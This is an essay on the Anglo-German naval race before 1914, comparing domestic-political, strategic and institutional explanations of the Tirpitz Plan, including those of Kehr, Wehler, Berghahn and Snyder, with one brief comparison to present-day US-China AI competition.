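# The Anglo-German naval race: domestic politics, strategic reaction and the comparison with AI

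## The naval race from 1897 to 1914

The Anglo-German naval race was a contest between the German Empire and Great Britain to build battleships before the First World War. Germany passed a law in 1898 that fixed the size of its battle fleet, doubled that size two years later, and enlarged or sped up the plan three more times by 1912. Britain already had the world's largest navy, and from 1909 it built so many new ships that Germany could not catch up. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, calls the race the most spectacular part of the naval build-up before 1914, but thinks it is misleading to call it the first modern arms race, as people often do.

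### Who decided in Berlin and London

Imperial Germany had an elected parliament that could refuse the government money but could not choose the government. Under the constitution of 1871 (translated in GHDI's *Constitution of the German Empire*), the king of Prussia was also German emperor. He appointed the chancellor, who headed the civil government, and he commanded the navy and decided its organisation. Laws needed a majority in both the Federal Council, where the governments of the member states cast 58 votes, 17 of them Prussia's, and the Reichstag, which an all-male electorate chose by secret ballot. The budget was a law and usually covered a single year, though the constitution allowed longer grants in particular cases. An emperor who wanted battleships therefore had to get the money from the Reichstag every year, unless he could persuade the deputies to commit themselves further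 ahead.

Wilhelm II, emperor from 1888, badly wanted battleships. Epkenhans, in *German Naval Strategy in World War I and World War II*, describes him as the first of his family with a real interest in naval affairs. For nine years he got little of what he wanted because the Reichstag kept cutting the estimates of his navy minister, Admiral von Hollmann, who resigned in 1897. Wilhelm replaced him with Alfred von Tirpitz, a judge's son who had made his name in the torpedo service.

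Tirpitz now ran the Imperial Naval Office, the ministry that drafted navy bills and budget estimates and defended both in the Reichstag. He did not command the fleet at sea, but he reported to the emperor in person. He held the post until March 1916, when he asked for a long holiday and Wilhelm, according to 1914-1918-Online, told him to request his dismissal instead. Bernhard von Bülow, an ambitious diplomat, became foreign secretary in 1897 and was chancellor from 1900 to 1909. His successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped for an understanding with Britain and was still in office when war broke out.

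In Britain the cabinet was drawn from Parliament and needed the support of the House of Commons, which approved the Navy Estimates every year. The First Lord of the Admiralty, a politician, answered for the navy in the cabinet, while the First Sea Lord, an admiral, was its professional head. Sir John Fisher, First Sea Lord from 1904 to 1910, pushed through the building of HMS *Dreadnought*. Sir Edward Grey was foreign secretary from 1905 until well into the war. Winston Churchill succeeded Reginald McKenna as First Lord in 1911.

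### Why navies counted battleships

A battleship was a large armoured ship that carried the heaviest guns afloat. Britain's *Majestic* class of the 1890s displaced about 15,000 tons and had four 12-inch guns behind as much as 14 inches of armour. No smaller ship could match one in a gun fight, so battleships fought other battleships, in lines. The winning fleet could then leave weaker vessels to blockade the enemy's ports and capture his merchant ships. The German navy office warned in a memorandum of 1900 that an enemy who had sunk the German fleet, or shut it up in harbour, could cut Germany off by watching only a few big seaports. It added that even one year of such a war would destroy the country's sea trade.

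Politicians therefore measured sea power by counting battleships. Lord George Hamilton, then First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons in March 1889 that British supremacy depended on "the number of battle ships we can put into line", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In the same speech he described what became known as the two-power standard, the rule that the British navy should at least equal the navies of any two other countries combined. He had read his predecessors' speeches and took this to be their leading idea.

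Around 1898 Britain exceeded that standard. In *The German Fleet* (1915), Archibald Hurd, a British writer on naval affairs, gives it 54 battleships of all ages, against 29 for France and 15 for Russia. Germany had 14, but only four were first-class, and those four carried so little coal (680 tons, while a *Majestic* could carry up to 1,850) that Hurd classed them as coast-defence vessels.

The usual unit of the count is the capital ship, meaning a battleship or a battle cruiser. Battle cruisers, which appeared after 1906, had guns of battleship size but gave up some armour for speed. The German laws use the term "large cruisers" instead, but German yards came to build these as battle cruisers during the race, so they belong in the total.

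### The laws of 1898 and 1900

Earlier German governments had drawn up shipbuilding plans for ten or twelve years, but, as Hurd explains, the Reichstag had never committed to more than the first year's instalment. Tirpitz asked for a law that would set how many ships the navy should have, when they should be ready, and at what age each should be replaced.

Hurd thought that the deputies who agreed to this had given away their power over the budget. He was writing in wartime and had little sympathy for anyone involved, and the law is less one-sided than he suggests. It leaves the money for each ship to the yearly budget and caps non-recurrent naval spending at 408.9 million marks over six years. Still, a deputy who refused the money for a ship that was due under the law would have been voting against a law the Reichstag itself had passed.

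The Navy Law of 10 April 1898 provided for 19 battleships, 8 armoured coast-defence ships, 12 large cruisers and 30 small ones. Twelve of the battleships already existed or were under construction, so the navy had to build seven more, if possible by the end of the financial year 1903. Battleships were to serve 25 years and large cruisers 20. *German Sea-Power* (Hurd and Castle, 1914) prints the law and its successors in English.

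Early in 1899 Tirpitz assured a Reichstag committee that nobody intended to bring in a new plan, but the government announced one before the end of the year. The law of 14 June 1900 repealed the first navy law and doubled the number of battleships to 38. In the memorandum accompanying the bill, the navy office conceded that the 1898 fleet could not have withstood a great naval power. The new fleet was to be strong enough that even the greatest sea power would endanger its own position in the world by fighting it, an idea that historians call the risk theory. The memorandum does not name Britain, but only Britain fitted its description of the greatest naval power, with 206 cruisers. Bönker gives the intended ratio of German to British capital ships as two to three.

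A schedule at the back of the 1900 law contained a further increase that was easy to overlook. It listed 27 ships, built or under construction, as battleships. Eight of them were the coast-defence ships, which were about 3,500 tons each, less than a quarter the size of a *Majestic*. This classification let the navy claim a full-sized battleship for each one when it was due for replacement.

### The amendments and the scare of 1909

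For several years Britain took note of the German program without building mainly against it. According to Bönker, France, Russia and the cost of keeping a navy all over the world mattered more to British planning until well after 1906. The situation changed as Japan destroyed most of Russia's fleet in the war of 1904–05 and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. The Admiralty also built HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns instead of four and gave its name to all later battleships of the kind. The navy commissioned it in December 1906, 17 months after the first order for materials, according to dates McKenna gave in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909).

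Germany adopted the new type at once and amended its Navy Law accordingly. The amendment of June 1906 added six large cruisers. The amendment of April 1908 alarmed the British most, although it added no ships. It cut the service life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, so replacements fell due sooner. German yards had been starting three capital ships a year, and they started four a year from 1908 to 1911.

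| Law | Battleships | Large cruisers | New ships a year needed to keep up those numbers | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1898 | 19 | 12 | 1.36 | First fixed fleet; eight coast-defence ships not counted here |
| June 1900 | 38 | 14 | 2.22 | Battleships doubled |
| June 1906 | 38 | 20 | 2.52 | Six more large cruisers |
| April 1908 | 38 | 20 | 2.90 | Battleships replaced after 20 years, not 25 |
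| June 1912 | 41 | 20 | 3.05 | Three more battleships, a third squadron in full commission |

The fourth column follows from the other figures. To maintain a fixed number of ships, a navy must each year start building that number divided by a ship's service life in years. In 1900 this was 38 divided by 25 plus 14 divided by 20, or a little over two. By 1912 it was 61 divided by 20, or about three. This steady rate of three a year was central to what historians call the Tirpitz Plan, a fleet of about sixty capital ships that would be replaced as they aged without the Reichstag ever again having to vote on the fleet's size. Epkenhans notes that many countries were building up their navies at the time, but that no other government took the decision away from its parliament in this way.

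In March 1909 the pace of German shipbuilding caused a public panic in Britain. McKenna, presenting the Navy Estimates, told the Commons that the government had recently thought it knew how fast Germany was building, but did not. The Spectator (1909), a London weekly, found the official forecasts of German strength so confused that it declined to discuss them. The estimates provided for four dreadnoughts, with four more if needed. In July, The Spectator (1909) reported, McKenna announced that the government would also have the second four ready by March 1912. This brought the year's program to eight, twice the number Germany was starting.

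### How the race faded

Several rounds of talks on limiting the fleets failed. The best known took place in February 1912, when Richard Haldane, the British secretary for war, went to Berlin while the German government was preparing another navy bill. The bill became law in June and mostly concerned readiness. Every autumn nearly a third of the crews finished their service and went home, and recruits, mostly from inland, took their places. Only 21 of the 58 capital ships then authorized by law would have been available at the start of a war. The new law raised the active fleet to 33 capital ships, provided for more than 14,000 extra men, and brought the legal total to 61 capital ships.

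Tirpitz never had the money to complete that fleet. According to Hurd and Castle, German naval spending had already grown from about £9.5 million in 1901–02 to an estimated £22.9 million in 1913–14. Germany's leaders were by then more worried about France and Russia, and they enlarged the army in 1912 and again in 1913, while the navy asked for new funds without success. Epkenhans writes that even Wilhelm had begun to lose interest. Grey and Bethmann Hollweg both thought it wiser to leave the naval question alone.

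In March 1913 Churchill told the Commons that the two governments practically agreed on the ratio between their fleets for the next few years. According to The Spectator, he added that they had reached the same opinion without making a bargain. Both countries kept building capital ships, Germany two or three a year and Britain four or five. In June 1914 a British squadron visited the German fleet at Kiel for the yearly regatta, and its admiral signalled friendship on leaving. About five weeks later the two countries were at war. In Bönker's view, the naval race had made both sides much more hostile but did not cause the decision to go to war.

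By Bönker's count, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction when war broke out, and Germany had 26.

### The question in dispute

Historians agree about most of these events but disagree about why Germany built the fleet. The German historian Eckart Kehr argued in 1930 that it resulted from a bargain between German industrialists and landowners. This report calls such views the domestic reading. In the strategic reading, the fleet was mainly a policy towards Britain, and each state then built in response to the other. The institutional reading emphasizes the navy office's own interests, the ideas about sea power then in fashion, and the wish for great-power status.

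Whether Britain could have stopped the race depends on what drove the German program. Suppose the British cabinet had ordered only four ships in 1909. If the program depended on an alliance of parties and interests inside Germany, they would still have wanted their ships, and British restraint would have saved Britain some money without changing much in Berlin. If the program was a response to the rivalry, restraint might have slowed it. Even then the effect is uncertain, because Germany was aiming for two thirds of Britain's naval strength and would have come closer to that goal if Britain built less. It is similarly unclear whether the United States or China would slow its work on artificial intelligence today if the other did.

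## Kehr's case that the fleet was a bargain between industry and landowners

The domestic reading begins with Eckart Kehr's *Schlachtflottenbau und Parteipolitik 1894–1901* ("Battle Fleet Building and Party Politics"), published in 1930, when he was still in his twenties. The book grew out of his doctoral thesis at the University of Berlin, where he studied under Friedrich Meinecke, a historian of political ideas. A fellow student, Gilbert (1988), in *Felix Gilbert on Being a Student of Friedrich Meinecke in the 1920s*, remembers Kehr as both highly intelligent and naive. Kehr came from a family of Prussian civil servants, distrusted wealth, and believed that people would accept the truth whatever their interests. According to Gilbert's summary, Kehr argued that Germany owed its navy to a compromise between the great landowners and the leaders of heavy industry.

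### The doctrine Kehr attacked

Most German historians of the time believed in the primacy of foreign policy. They traced the idea to Leopold von Ranke, who had founded their discipline in the nineteenth century. Ranke thought that a state's rank in the world depends on how independent it is, and that it must arrange its affairs at home to stay independent. Koch, in *The Origins of the First World War*, thinks this view came naturally to people who had long lived in a loose federation surrounded by centralised nation states. After 1919 German historians had another reason to keep it. The victors had written German responsibility for the war into the Treaty of Versailles, and a historian who attributed the emperor's policy to quarrels inside Germany seemed to be accepting that responsibility.

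Historians who followed the doctrine explained the fleet through diplomacy. In their account, Germany built ships because other powers were pressing it, and the great missed chance was the failure of alliance talks with Britain around 1900. Meinecke wrote a book about those talks. According to Zhao Guangrui's (赵光锐, 2021) Chinese study of Kehr and his critics, *对外政策优先还是国内政治优先*, Kehr complained that Meinecke, his teacher, had reduced foreign policy to move and countermove, like a game in a closed room.

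Kehr called his principle the primacy of domestic politics. He did not rule out that a foreign threat could drive policy, but he wanted proof in each case that the motive was purely foreign. He thought that if people in a country wanted conflicting things abroad, the historian should find out what divided them at home. In the 1890s, for example, German landowners wanted to keep Russian grain out, while German manufacturers wanted to sell to Russia.

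### What each side got

In Kehr's view, the owners of heavy industry and large estates in 1890s Germany competed for control of the state, but both feared the labour movement. The Social Democrats had won the most votes at every national election since 1890. He argued that fear of the Social Democrats pushed industrialists and landowners into a deal, and that the fleet was industry's share of it.

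Steelmakers wanted steady orders. The Krupp company of Essen, Germany's largest arms maker, opened a new armour-plate works in 1890–91 only after the navy office had pressed it to. Mollin, in *"Schlachtflottenbau" vor 1914*, attributes this reluctance to uncertainty about future demand. In March 1900 one of Krupp's directors wrote to the owner about the prospect of long, regular and substantial work for the rolling mill. Mollin thinks that prospect became secure only when the Reichstag passed the second Navy Law a few months later. Krupp had also acquired a shipyard in 1896. A law that fixed the number of battleships for decades ahead suited such a firm far better than a budget that deputies could cut every spring.

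The landowners had no comparable use for ships. Many of them grew rye and wheat on large estates in eastern Prussia, and imports from Russia and overseas were pushing down grain prices. Since 1887 Germany had charged a duty of 5 marks on every 100 kilograms of either grain. Leo von Caprivi, chancellor from 1890 to 1894, lowered it to 3.50 marks in trade treaties that gave German manufacturers better access to foreign markets. The treaties ran until the end of 1903, so everyone who bargained over the navy in 1898 and 1900 knew that the Reichstag would soon have to settle a new tariff.

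Germany passed a higher grain tariff in December 1902. From March 1906, even imports from countries with a trade treaty would be charged at least 5.50 marks on wheat and 5 marks on rye, increases of 57 and 43 per cent. The Agrarian League, the landowners' main lobby, had demanded 7.50 marks and fought the bill as too weak. If the tariff was the landowners' reward for accepting the fleet, it came two and a half years after they had let the second Navy Law through and gave them less than they had asked for.

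Johannes von Miquel, the Prussian finance minister, was the chief promoter of an alliance between the two groups. His policy is known as *Sammlungspolitik*, the politics of rallying together. In Kehr's reconstruction, which Zhao sets out, higher grain duties would win over the landowners and also bring in money for the navy. Industry would lose from the duties, since dearer bread led workers to ask for higher wages, but warship orders would make up for this. But the tariff law of 1902 reserved the extra revenue from the food duties for the insurance of widows and orphans, as the Catholic Centre Party had demanded.

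The Centre represented Germany's Catholic minority and held about a quarter of the seats in the Reichstag. Bismarck had treated it as an enemy of the state in the 1870s, but by the late 1890s the government could hardly find a majority without it. Kehr thought the party's reward for supporting both tariffs and ships was to keep this commanding position. He described the alliance between the Junkers (the Prussian landed nobility) and the Catholic leadership as the basis of the tariff policy and the precondition for the fleet.

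The industrialists and landowners had little in common except their opposition to the Social Democrats, which Kehr argued would not have kept them together for long. The fleet and an active overseas policy gave them a joint project, and they moved closer together as the Social Democrats fought the naval program harder. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, a guide to writing on naval history, describes Kehr's book as an indictment of the "feudalization" of the bourgeoisie. The term refers to Kehr's charge that factory owners who might have demanded a stronger parliament attached themselves to the nobility instead.

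The merchants of Hamburg and the other old trading ports supported the fleet and hoped it would come with a liberal trade policy. Mollin counts them among the losers because they got high tariffs instead. The tariffs also made bread more expensive for workers.

Kehr concluded that no urgent danger abroad lay behind either Navy Law, and that foreign policy did not drive German armament until at least 1912. In his view, the government talked about foreign threats and colonies to rouse the public. His evidence supports a narrower claim much better, that the fleet offered something to several groups who could otherwise have blocked it. It does less to explain why Germany built battleships in particular. Mollin notes that Krupp often did better out of smaller ships, and that the British arms firm Vickers made its largest profits on submarines. Battleships took two or three years to build, and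 the navy kept changing the design during construction, at a cost the builder could not fully pass on. A steelmaker had good reason to want a large naval program, but not necessarily the one Tirpitz wrote.

### A quarrel with Russia and a quarrel with Britain

Kehr also used the bargain to explain why Germany became so isolated. The manufacturers competed with British firms worldwide, but they sold to Russia and wanted to stay on good terms with it. The landowners sympathised with Russia's conservative monarchy but wanted Russian grain kept out. They also disliked Britain as the home of industrial capitalism and feared that Germany would become like it, though this did Britain no harm as long as they opposed the fleet.

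If industry alone had made policy, then, Germany would have built its fleet and sought good relations with Russia. The landowners alone would have taxed Russian grain without challenging the British navy. To hold both groups together, the government had to adopt both the tariff and the fleet, which antagonized both countries. Russia answered the grain duties with restrictions on German manufactures and drew closer to France, which lent it money, while the fleet alarmed the British.

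The chronology only partly fits Kehr's case. France and Russia had allied by 1894, the year Caprivi lowered the duty on Russian grain, so neither *Sammlungspolitik* nor the 1902 tariff can have caused the alliance. At most they made it harder for Germany to win Russia back.

Kehr also believed that the tariffs and navy bills had ruined the alliance talks with Britain. Zhao reports that Koch rejected this in a 1969 article, arguing that economic pressure played no part in the talks, that naval armament was a marginal issue, and that Britain was unwilling to give up its freedom of action in any case. A few years later, the British historian Paul Kennedy found instead that Tirpitz's naval plans were the decisive reason Germany turned the alliance down, followed by colonial ambitions. If Kennedy is right, Germany did lose a possible ally because of the fleet. But this does not show why Germany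 wanted the fleet, since a government planning to challenge Britain at sea would also have refused an alliance.

### Rejection, revival and social imperialism

Meinecke had doubts about Kehr's explanation, but the research impressed him so much that he praised the manuscript in print before Kehr had found a publisher. Others were hostile. In 1931 Hans Rothfels, a professor at Königsberg, blocked Kehr's attempt to qualify as a university teacher there. Gerhard Ritter of Freiburg called him a Bolshevik in a private letter and suggested that Russia would be a better place for him to teach.

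Ritter and Meinecke also advised the Prussian government that year against giving Kehr a prize for a later manuscript, on Prussian economic policy in the Napoleonic period. The document collection *Eckart Kehr* includes their reports and some of Kehr's letters. Ritter thought Kehr had written the work out of hatred. Meinecke, who regretted having to agree, compared his former student to a detective who follows certain tracks so fanatically that he no longer understands the whole. Later critics made much the same complaint about the fleet book.

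Kehr was unrepentant, and in November 1932 he told a friend that his next publication would let him bury Ritter "morally and scientifically". He then left for the United States on a Rockefeller grant, with help from the historian Charles Beard. Beard had reviewed the fleet book and later applied its method to the American navy. Kehr died of a congenital heart defect in Washington in May 1933, aged thirty.

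Koch believes that Kehr destroyed the effect of his own work by overstating his case. Zhao puts more of the blame on the politics of the older professors, and Ritter's letter is good evidence for that. Few German historians took up Kehr's argument for thirty years. In 1961 Fritz Fischer, a historian at Hamburg, reopened the question of Germany's responsibility for the First World War, and younger scholars began to look for the war's causes inside German society. One of them, Hans-Ulrich Wehler, published Kehr's essays in 1965 as *Der Primat der Innenpolitik* ("The Primacy of Domestic Politics"). New printings of the fleet book and an English translation followed.

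Wehler's own contribution was the theory of social imperialism. He argued that the rulers of imperial Germany used overseas expansion to soften economic slumps, win ordinary people over to the existing order and put off democratic reform. Kehr had an early form of this idea, since he thought the government provoked crises abroad to create unity at home. But he was mainly interested in what the elites gave one another, while Wehler was more interested in what they hoped to achieve among the rest of the population.

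The favourite evidence for social imperialism is a letter that Tirpitz wrote in December 1895, eighteen months before he took over the navy office. He told a former head of the Admiralty that Germany should promote its interests at sea, partly because so great a national task, and the profits it would bring, offered "a strong palliative against educated and uneducated Social Democrats". Mollin, who quotes the letter, thinks historians have made too much of it, and Tirpitz does present the palliative as one reason among others. But others had similar hopes. Epkenhans (2004), in *Schlachtflottenbau und Werftindustrie 1897-1914*, finds that people who believed in sea power often also hoped that success abroad and general prosperity would absorb the shocks of rapid industrial growth.

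Kehr's bargain and Wehler's theory do not fit together easily, because the tariff raised the price of bread for the workers whose loyalty the fleet was supposed to win. In 1912 the Social Democrats became the largest party in the Reichstag, with 110 of its 397 seats. If the government was trying to win the workers over, it failed, but that failure does not prove that it never tried.

### Berghahn and the fleet that replaced itself

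In *Der Tirpitz-Plan* (1971), Volker Berghahn shifted the focus from the parties to the navy office and the emperor. He called the plan a strategy for dealing with a domestic crisis. Mollin's summary of the research distinguishes three domestic purposes for the fleet: to unite the leaders of trade, industry and agriculture, to draw workers away from the class struggle, and to strengthen the emperor against parliament. Kehr had concentrated on the first and Wehler on the second. Berghahn gave the third much more weight than either of them did. He thought the fleet was meant to make Wilhelm II popular enough to rule with less regard for the Reichstag, and that the deputies were to lose control of the navy's finances.

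The second part of that design depended on a permanent building rate of three ships a year. A fleet of sixty needs three replacements a year if each ship serves 20 years, but only 2.4 if each serves 25, so shortening the service life in 1908 mattered as much to Tirpitz as adding ships would have.

In the short run the yards did not build at an even rate. The 1908 schedule provided for four new ships a year from 1908 to 1911, then only two a year until 1917, when enough old ships would be due for replacement to raise the number to three. Tirpitz feared that the Reichstag would get used to paying for two. This fear, which had nothing to do with how many ships Britain was building, was one of his reasons for wanting another navy bill in 1912.

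The deputies could not repeal such a law by themselves. They needed the consent of the Federal Council, where the constitution gave Prussia, and so the emperor, the deciding vote on navy bills whenever it wanted to keep the existing law. If voters had elected a Social Democratic majority in 1930, the law would still have required the replacement of three battleships that year, and the majority could not have repealed that requirement against the emperor's will.

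The Reichstag could still have refused to pay for the ships. The Navy Laws fixed their number but not their price, and dreadnoughts were far more expensive than the battleships they replaced. Between 1906 and 1909 the naval budget rose from 259 million marks to 419 million. To cover this, the government needed new taxes, which the Reichstag had to approve. Mollin points out that the British government began to tax large landed estates in 1889 to help pay for its navy, while the Conservatives and their agrarian allies in the Reichstag held off comparable taxes until 1913. Bönker likewise attributes Germany's growing difficulty in raising money for the fleet to political obstacles at home. Because the landowners had agreed to the ships but not to paying for them, the Reichstag kept much of the power that the plan was meant to take away.

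### Snyder's theory of logrolling

The American political scientist Jack Snyder turned the German case into a general theory in *Myths of Empire* (1991) to explain why great powers sometimes expand until they have united most of their neighbours against them. His explanation relies on logrolling, a term from American politics for an exchange in which each legislator votes for the other's project.

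A small example shows how this can leave a country worse off. Suppose a fleet is worth 12 units to industry and a tariff is worth 12 to the landowners. Each policy costs 15, split equally among industry, landowners and everyone else, so each group pays 5 per policy.

| | Fleet only | Tariff only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | +7 | −5 | +2 |
| Landowners | −5 | +7 | +2 |
| Everyone else | −5 | −5 | −10 |
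| Whole country | −3 | −3 | −6 |

Neither group would support the other's project for its own sake, but each prefers having both projects to having neither, so they vote for both. The country then loses twice as much as it would from one project.

In foreign policy, several projects together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because each may add an enemy and the enemies may combine. Snyder's German coalition includes the army as well as industry, the navy and the landowners. The tariff antagonised Russia, the fleet antagonised Britain, and the army planned to open any war with a rapid offensive against France. No member had set out to fight all three powers at once, but each got the policy it cared about most and put up with the others.

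Snyder thought this was most likely in countries that had industrialised late and fast, such as Germany and Japan, where a few compact groups held most of the power. In a democracy, the people in the third row of the table can vote against the deal. The members of such a coalition also have to justify their projects to the public with what Snyder calls myths, such as the idea that threats will make other countries back down, and some leaders end up believing them.

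Snyder's theory does not depend on a fear of socialism, so it is easier to apply to other countries than Kehr's. But it does not independently support Kehr, because if Kehr, Wehler and Berghahn misread the politics of the Navy Laws, Snyder did too. Zhao notes that he relied heavily on their work for his German case.

### Where the objections land

Kehr's and Snyder's explanations both depend on a working alliance between industrialists and landowners. Geoff Eley, a British historian of the German right, argues that this alliance was fragile and that *Sammlungspolitik* never achieved what its inventors wanted. If Eley is right, both explanations are seriously weakened. Berghahn's is weakened less, because an admiral could plan to escape the Reichstag's control whether or not its parties cooperated.

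Kehr's picture of the Social Democrats, the supposed target of the bargain, also has problems. William Maehl, an American historian whose work Zhao describes, studied why their leader, August Bebel, opposed the navy bill of 1900. Bebel thought the fleet would burden workers, but he objected mainly on foreign policy grounds, because he expected it to drive Britain towards France and Russia and leave Germany isolated.

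Grimmer-Solem's *Imperialist Socialism of the Chair* challenges Wehler's theory by examining Gustav Schmoller, an economist and social reformer who campaigned for the fleet. Schmoller was the most likely person to present the navy as a remedy for class conflict, yet Grimmer-Solem finds neither social reform nor social imperialism in what Schmoller wrote and did about world policy between 1897 and 1905. Schmoller wrote about economic competition and the struggle between great powers, and Grimmer-Solem sees no sign that the government had manipulated him into it. This evidence concerns only one man and does not bear on the exchange of ships for tariffs.

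The comparison with other countries also weakens the industrial half of Kehr's argument. Mollin shows that Vickers in Britain and the steelmakers Bethlehem and Carnegie in the United States turned to naval work, much as German firms did, because demand for rails and other steel had fallen. Steelmakers' need for orders therefore cannot explain what was peculiar to Germany. The power of its landowners and the weakness of its parliament are better explanations. Britain had no grain lobby of comparable strength, and its parliament did not have to defend its control of the budget against an emperor.

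According to Zhao, the most criticized part of Kehr's argument is the claim that the motives for the fleet were purely domestic. Critics point to the arms race with Britain and to the German navy's war plans, which are hard to explain as the result of a dispute over tariffs. Berghahn, by contrast, left open whether domestic or foreign policy came first, in a note that Mollin cites. He also described the Tirpitz Plan as directed against Britain as well as the Reichstag.

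## The case that the fleet was aimed at Britain and each side answered the other

Tirpitz and his staff wrote about Britain far more openly in private than the government spoke about it in the Reichstag. Their papers are the best evidence for the first claim of the strategic reading, that Germany built its fleet to put pressure on Britain. The second claim, that each country then armed because it feared the other, rests on different evidence, and a historian can accept one claim and reject the other.

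### What Tirpitz wanted a fleet for

In January 1896 Wilhelm II sent a telegram to the president of the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa, congratulating him on defeating a raid from British territory. The telegram enraged the British, and Germany had no means of helping the Transvaal if Britain chose to act. Tirpitz thought Germany had blundered. In *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a letter he wrote that February to Albrecht von Stosch, a former head of the navy, he explained that the army could put pressure on Germany's neighbours but was of little use further away, so Germany would lose overseas disputes until it had a navy. He even thought that Britain, in a quarrel with France and Russia, might prefer Germany as an enemy, because Germany was a rich prize and would profit at Britain's expense if it stayed neutral.

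Tirpitz then considered how Germany could fight Britain with the ships it had. Cruisers sent against British trade would not last long, because Britain had ports and coal everywhere and Germany had no ports abroad. That left the battle fleet, which would have to gather in the North Sea. It might beat off one badly planned attack but would not survive another. Perhaps the only chance was to mobilize a few days faster than Britain, send everything into the Thames, seize merchant ships and threaten to shell parts of London until the British agreed to terms. Tirpitz called this an act of desperation. Once Germany had two or three modern squadrons, he wrote, London would find it "worthy of respect under all circumstances and in all matters".

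Less than two months earlier, Tirpitz had recommended sea power to Stosch as a palliative against Social Democrats. His February letter to Stosch does not mention them. Domestic politics comes up mainly as an obstacle, and Tirpitz would have welcomed a worse humiliation abroad if it had persuaded the deputies to pay for a fleet. In Wehler's theory, success abroad serves a domestic purpose, whereas here Tirpitz wanted to use domestic opinion to get a fleet for use abroad. Still, he was writing in the middle of a quarrel with Britain, so he was likely to dwell on that country.

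He had some reason to worry about British sea power. In 1897 the British Foreign Office warned the German ambassador that interference in the Transvaal could lead to war, and threatened a blockade (Skold, *The Race with No Finish Line*, 2023).

Tirpitz took over the navy office that June and set out his plan in a memorandum for the emperor. He named Britain as Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. He wrote that Germany needed naval force against Britain "as a political power factor", according to a passage from Steinberg's work quoted on the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The fleet was to be at its strongest between the Thames and Heligoland, an island off the German coast. According to Lernhelfer's German study guide *Militarismus*, Tirpitz expected that a fleet able to attack the British home fleet would force Britain to recall squadrons from the Mediterranean and the Far East,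 leaving its possessions there unprotected.

But Prince Hohenlohe, the chancellor, assured the Reichstag that Germany did not intend to challenge other powers. The navy office wrote in a 1900 memorandum that the first Navy Law, drafted in the summer of 1897, had not allowed for a war with Britain, though Tirpitz had been thinking about one that same summer. Admiral von der Goltz, a retired navy chief, was blunter. Hurd quotes him as saying in 1900 that there was nothing improbable about a war with England, that Britain had to scatter its ships around the world, and that Germany could gain "a momentary superiority" by mobilizing quickly.

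The choice of ships is also evidence, though weaker, that Britain was the target. The army would decide any war against France or Russia, which both bordered Germany. Guarding distant colonies and shipping required long-range cruisers and foreign bases. A battle fleet in the North Sea was most useful against Britain, the only European great power that the German army could not reach by land. But France and Russia together had 44 battleships around 1898, so a planner who feared those two countries could also have asked for 38. Tirpitz told Stosch that the naval high command had so far planned mainly for a war against them. The case that Britain was the target therefore rests mostly on what Tirpitz and his office wrote.

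### The risk theory

In the 1900 memorandum, the navy office explained how a weaker fleet could protect Germany. Britain had to guard a worldwide empire, so it could not normally send all its strength to the North Sea, where Germany would have its whole battle fleet. If the British gathered a much larger force there, they would win the battle but lose so many ships that the rest of their navy could no longer protect Britain's position in the world. A British government that understood this would leave Germany alone.

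Hurd's figures for about 1898 show how much the theory depended on other countries. Britain had ten more battleships than France and Russia combined, so it would fall below the two-power standard if it lost more than ten in destroying the German fleet. If Russia were friendly, Britain would have a margin of 25 over France alone. If France were friendly too, no European rival would be left to take advantage of Britain's losses.

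*The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), an internal draft from the Imperial Naval Office's budget department, describes a more direct threat than the published memorandum, which refers only to Britain's position in the world. According to the draft, Britain's trade was vulnerable, but Germany lacked the bases to attack it. Britain had no army that could defend the country if its home fleet lost a battle. If Germany could take on that fleet, the British would have to consider what might happen to them afterwards. The department expected to deter Britain by making an invasion conceivable.

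The same reasoning led to Tirpitz's long-term target of 60 battleships. Seligmann, a British naval historian, explains that Britain would then need at least 90 to be certain of victory. Tirpitz did not believe that Britain could pay for 90 or find the crews. If each ship served 20 years, a fleet of 90 would need four or five new ships every year, against Germany's three. Germany could also conscript its sailors, while Britain relied on volunteers. Tirpitz was wrong about the money. According to Hurd's table, Britain began an average of more than five capital ships a year in the five years from 1909.

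The budget department had another reason to think that Britain would fall behind. A large navy has many old ships to replace, so much of what it builds only keeps its numbers steady. The German fleet was small, so most of its new ships would make it bigger. Officials expected it to grow from one third of British strength to two thirds. They also planned to keep two thirds of its tonnage in service, and estimated the British share at one third. On those figures, Germany would have had a third more tonnage in service than Britain, which helps explain why they thought a fleet two thirds as strong was enough.

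The argument about replacements works only if the British naval budget stays roughly the same, since a country willing to spend more can replace its old ships and still expand its fleet. Germany would face the same burden once its own fleet began to age.

According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, Tirpitz wanted the fleet not only to keep Germany safe but also to make Britain accept it as an equal world empire. Echevarria (2015), in *Strategy and Arms Races*, calls this second aim coercion, which means making an opponent do something, such as give up territory or privileges. Coercion is usually harder than deterrence, which only requires persuading an opponent not to act. If Britain had no plan to attack Germany, it could comply with the deterrent without changing anything. Accepting Germany as an equal meant giving something up, and Britain could look for a way to make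 itself safe that required a smaller sacrifice.

### Which assumptions failed

The plan depended on several things that Germany did not control.

| What Tirpitz counted on | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's rivalry with France and Russia would last | Britain settled its disputes with both, and Japan destroyed most of Russia's fleet | 1904–1907 |
| Britain could not concentrate its fleet in home waters | An alliance with Japan eased its task in East Asia, and Fisher brought ships home | 1902–1905 |
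| Germany would survive the years when its fleet was large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it | Britain did not attack | Held |
| Britain could not or would not outbuild Germany | Britain ordered eight capital ships in a single year | 1909 |

Echevarria thinks the agreements with Japan and Russia were enough to invalidate the risk theory. He adds that Tirpitz had not allowed for the growing cost of the German army and its aircraft, which competed with the navy for money. *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (Bellin, 2023) notes that Britain and France began to coordinate their fleets in 1912.

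Tirpitz was unlucky in some of this, since he could hardly have foreseen Japan's defeat of the Russian navy. But his plan also undermined itself, because the more dangerous Germany became to Britain, the more Britain stood to gain from ending its old quarrels with France and Russia. Britain responded by settling them.

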